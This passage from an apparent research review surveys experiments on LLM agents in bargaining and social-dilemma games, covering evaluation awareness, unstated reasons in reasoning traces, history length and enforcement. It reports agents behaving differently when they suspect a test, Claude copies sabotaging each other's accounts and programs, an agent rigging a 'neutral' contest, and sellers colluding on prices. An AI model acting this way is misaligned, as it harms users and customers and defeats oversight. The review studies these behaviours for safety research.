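GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an evaluation in only 4 of its 400 responses. Even models that had just read that they were in an evaluation usually didn't mention it, so these rates are minimums. The researchers could read GLM's full reasoning but only summaries for the other two models, which may explain part of the difference in rates.

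An agent that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it otherwise would if it thinks the test is about safety, or bargain harder if it thinks the test is about skill. It is therefore hard to tell which way the results are biased. Findings about deception, broken promises and threats are the most vulnerable to this bias.

### Reasons that agents leave out

Written reasoning is of limited help because it often doesn't show what the agent was responding to. Perrault and Wilder measured how much of two changes in behavior, one caused by publicity and one by the mention of video games, came from responses that gave the matching reason. Suppose publicity leads an agent to cooperate in 20 more cases out of 100, but the agent mentions its reputation in only 5 of those 20. Someone reading the reasoning would miss three quarters of the effect.

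In most settings, most of the change in GLM came from responses that stated the reason. Among the exceptions, GLM treated the model that played video games noticeably differently when it assigned preferred tasks, and its reasoning didn't clearly explain why. GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries understated or almost entirely omitted several changes. Claude's summaries were more informative but also missed some. Where only a summary is available, the full reasoning may have included a reason that the summary left out.

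Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, looked for unstated reasons inside a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They estimated from the model's internal activity which words it was inclined to produce. In one round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the word "exploit" appeared in these estimates about 600 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model wrote it, and again long afterward, though the model wrote it only once.

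This weakens every finding that depends on searching the reasoning for phrases. Talk of leverage in o3's reasoning is evidence that o3 was considering it, but the absence of such talk in another model's reasoning is much weaker evidence that the model wasn't.

### Longer relationships

Most of the games end within ten rounds, but agents that work for firms might deal with each other for years. *The Memory Curse* (May 2026) ran four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds with seven open-weight models and varied only how many past rounds the agents could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, agents cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. The table gives some examples.

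| | Last 2 rounds visible | Last 10 | Last 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, public goods | 74.0% | 75.0% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The length of the history made more difference for GPT-OSS-20B than most of the remedies in this field, even though an experimenter might choose it just to keep the prompt short. Not every decline was large; Mistral-7B's cooperation in the trust game fell only from 37.8% to 34.8%.

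The cause was mostly the content of the history. When the experimenters still showed 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. Written reasoning often made the problem worse. In its hardest game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9% of the time with written reasoning and 100% of the time without it.

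The short history visible to agents weakens conclusions about repetition in particular. In *CoopEval*, repeated play brought average payoffs close to the maximum once the weaker models had disappeared, but the agents could see only the last three rounds. Repeated play might do much worse if agents could see a longer record of old grievances.

### Who enforces and who chooses when

Only the good results with contracts and mediators depended on software that enforced everything. Some agents signed contracts that lost them money, and unreliable enforcement would hardly have helped them.

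The agents also had no way to choose when to commit, refuse to learn what the other side had done, or hand the negotiation to a modified successor. DiGiovanni expects that advanced systems might do all three. So we have no measurement of how often language models would enter a race to commit first, which is one of the main ways capable agents might end up in conflict.

There is slightly more evidence on how agents respond to information about each other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma in which each received a score for how similar its counterpart was to it. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched to full cooperation abruptly as the score rose, while Gemini and Grok changed more gradually. Cooperation became much harder with more than two players. The experimenters supplied the score, whereas in a real negotiation each side would have a reason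 to look more similar than it is, and the other would have to check whether the similarity was real.

### Agents with real tools

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments that are less like games. In one, inspired by behavior the company had seen in real deployments, three copies of a Claude model worked on virtual machines. Each was told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none had information about the others. Only one version could run in the end, but almost any settlement was better than a conflict that left the program unusable.

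All the models soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down the others' programs, and disguised their code as somebody else's. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't end within the four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent had locked the others out before letting them back in.

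In most bargaining games, the experimenter fixes what each side gets if they fail to agree, often at zero. Here the agents could make disagreement worse for each other, and they did so even though nothing in their instructions suggested it. Experiments in which both sides can simply walk away may therefore understate how bad a breakdown would be between agents with access to real systems.

Several groups of Mythos 5 agents resolved their disagreement by devising a contest to see which version ran fastest. The losing agents accepted the result even though no software enforced it. The procedure was not obviously fair. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favor it, and the users of the losing agents didn't get what they had asked for.

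Agents can also agree too easily. When Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods with the same wholesale price, those with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Those without one matched each other's prices to the penny on a public board. The sellers avoided a price war, but their customers would have paid higher prices.

In another test, four agents on the same side had to choose between two options, and each held facts that the others lacked. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. So agents that fail to share useful information in a negotiation may not be withholding it on purpose.

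These tests used only Anthropic's own models, mostly in closed environments. Project Deal involved real goods, but the traders were colleagues. Incidents outside the laboratory are more realistic but harder to interpret. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, some appeared to give up their own chance of success to help the group. Perrault and Wilder note that such agents may care about the group, expect similar agents to serve the same goals, or find it easy to coordinate with near-copies of themselves. They add that the public evidence is not enough to tell which. Experiments can test these explanations separately by changing one factor at a time.

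### What a small game can establish

A controlled game is well suited to showing that a remedy is not enough. When Yao and colleagues showed two agents each other's projects, the agents broke agreements almost as often as before. If agents break agreements in a four-round game with nothing hidden, partial disclosure is unlikely to stop similar agents from doing so in a harder setting. This argument is weaker for more capable agents, which might not forget what they agreed to.

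A game can also expose the cause of a failure. Das and Dube had their model play 30 rounds against simple programs, including tit-for-tat. After a few mutual defections, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a program that always defects, so it kept defecting. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where its reasoning ended with the wrong opponent, it had identified the right one earlier. The model could see only the last ten rounds, and once those were all mutual defections, the two programs looked the same. A longer record would have helped here, even though longer records reduced cooperation in *The Memory Curse*. Either effect would probably be hard to find by watching agents negotiate outside an experiment.

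Finally, researchers can repeat the same game with each new generation of models, as Anthropic did with the programming conflict. They need to check their measurements as carefully as they check the models. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its first release, in which the software recorded default values as choices and an unnoticed zero created a dramatic result. The corrected scores don't rise steadily from one model version to the next, so two versions are too few to show a trend.

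### Incentives and habits

A result is more likely to hold for later systems if it follows from the rules of the game and the agents' interest in doing well than if it comes from a habit that current models happened to learn in training. One way to tell the difference is to change the incentives and see whether behavior changes. Huynh and colleagues asked their models which strategy would earn more at different levels of risk. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, but with the original prompt they contributed about the same at low risk as at high risk. Extreme caution could explain some of this, but not why Claude and Gemini also contributed when the risk was zero, which looks like habit.

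The table sorts some of the earlier findings in this way. The sorting is a judgment, and some results rest on both.

| Finding | Probably rests on | What could change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With full information, whoever makes the only offer takes nearly everything | Incentives | Rules that let both sides make offers |
| Agents attack at once when they know the final period | Incentives | Something to lose after the game ends |
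| GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 settle on balanced prices when talks are longer | Habit | Training that rewards a larger share |
| Sellers who know the buyer's priorities concede without asking for anything back | Habit or lack of skill | Better bargaining |
| A long record of defections reduces cooperation | Habit | A small amount of training |

*The Memory Curse* directly supports the last row. It trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, the model's cooperation rate rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game and from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, which it wasn't trained on. Since 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. Either way, a developer can change such a habit quickly, and owners who keep whichever agent earns the most may change it unintentionally.

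The theorem behind *CoopEval* should hold for any agents that care about their payoffs. But incentives often allow several outcomes, so whether agents settle on a good contract may depend on their dispositions. Perrault and Wilder expect developers to give later models more lasting dispositions toward other agents, because a model that changes its behavior with every prompt is less useful as an independent worker. Measurements of those dispositions would then predict more of a model's behavior than they do now.

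### A more informative experiment

Researchers have built some of the parts for a better test. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes a system that invents new games, changes one feature, and compares the result with a matched control. It doesn't tell players that they are in an evaluation, though they may still guess. Human reviewers found its scripted opponents realistic in 13 of 30 games. When a program made only the key move and a language model handled the rest, the figure rose to 29 of 30.

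Suppose two agents work for different owners who share a limited budget of computing time, with real software projects to finish. Before they negotiate, each has a period in which it can do any of the following:

- post a binding rule on a shared server, such as "never accept less than half"
- read the other agent's rule, or visibly refuse to read it
- hand over to one of several successors, including one trained to have a surrogate goal.

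The server would enforce only what the agents chose to post. One group of pairs would have no server, a second could post only fixed demands, a third could post conditional rules, and a fourth could add a clause that makes a failed negotiation less destructive. The researchers would record when each agent committed, what it demanded, how often talks failed and what each owner received.

Researchers could test whether agents are acting out of habit by multiplying all the payoffs by ten, which shouldn't change their behavior, and by lowering only the payoff for failing to agree, which should. Some pairs would be copies of the same model and others would be different models, and some pairs would negotiate 80 times instead of once. Half of the agents would read that they were in a test. If 20% of negotiations failed in one group and 10% in another, about 200 negotiations in each group would give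 an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The comparison between the first two groups would matter most. If talks failed more often when agents could post fixed demands, and the failures came from pairs in which both agents had committed without reading, that would be the first direct evidence that language models race to commit. If the clause in the fourth group then reduced the damage without raising opening demands, it would have passed a test that has not yet been run on any safe Pareto improvement.
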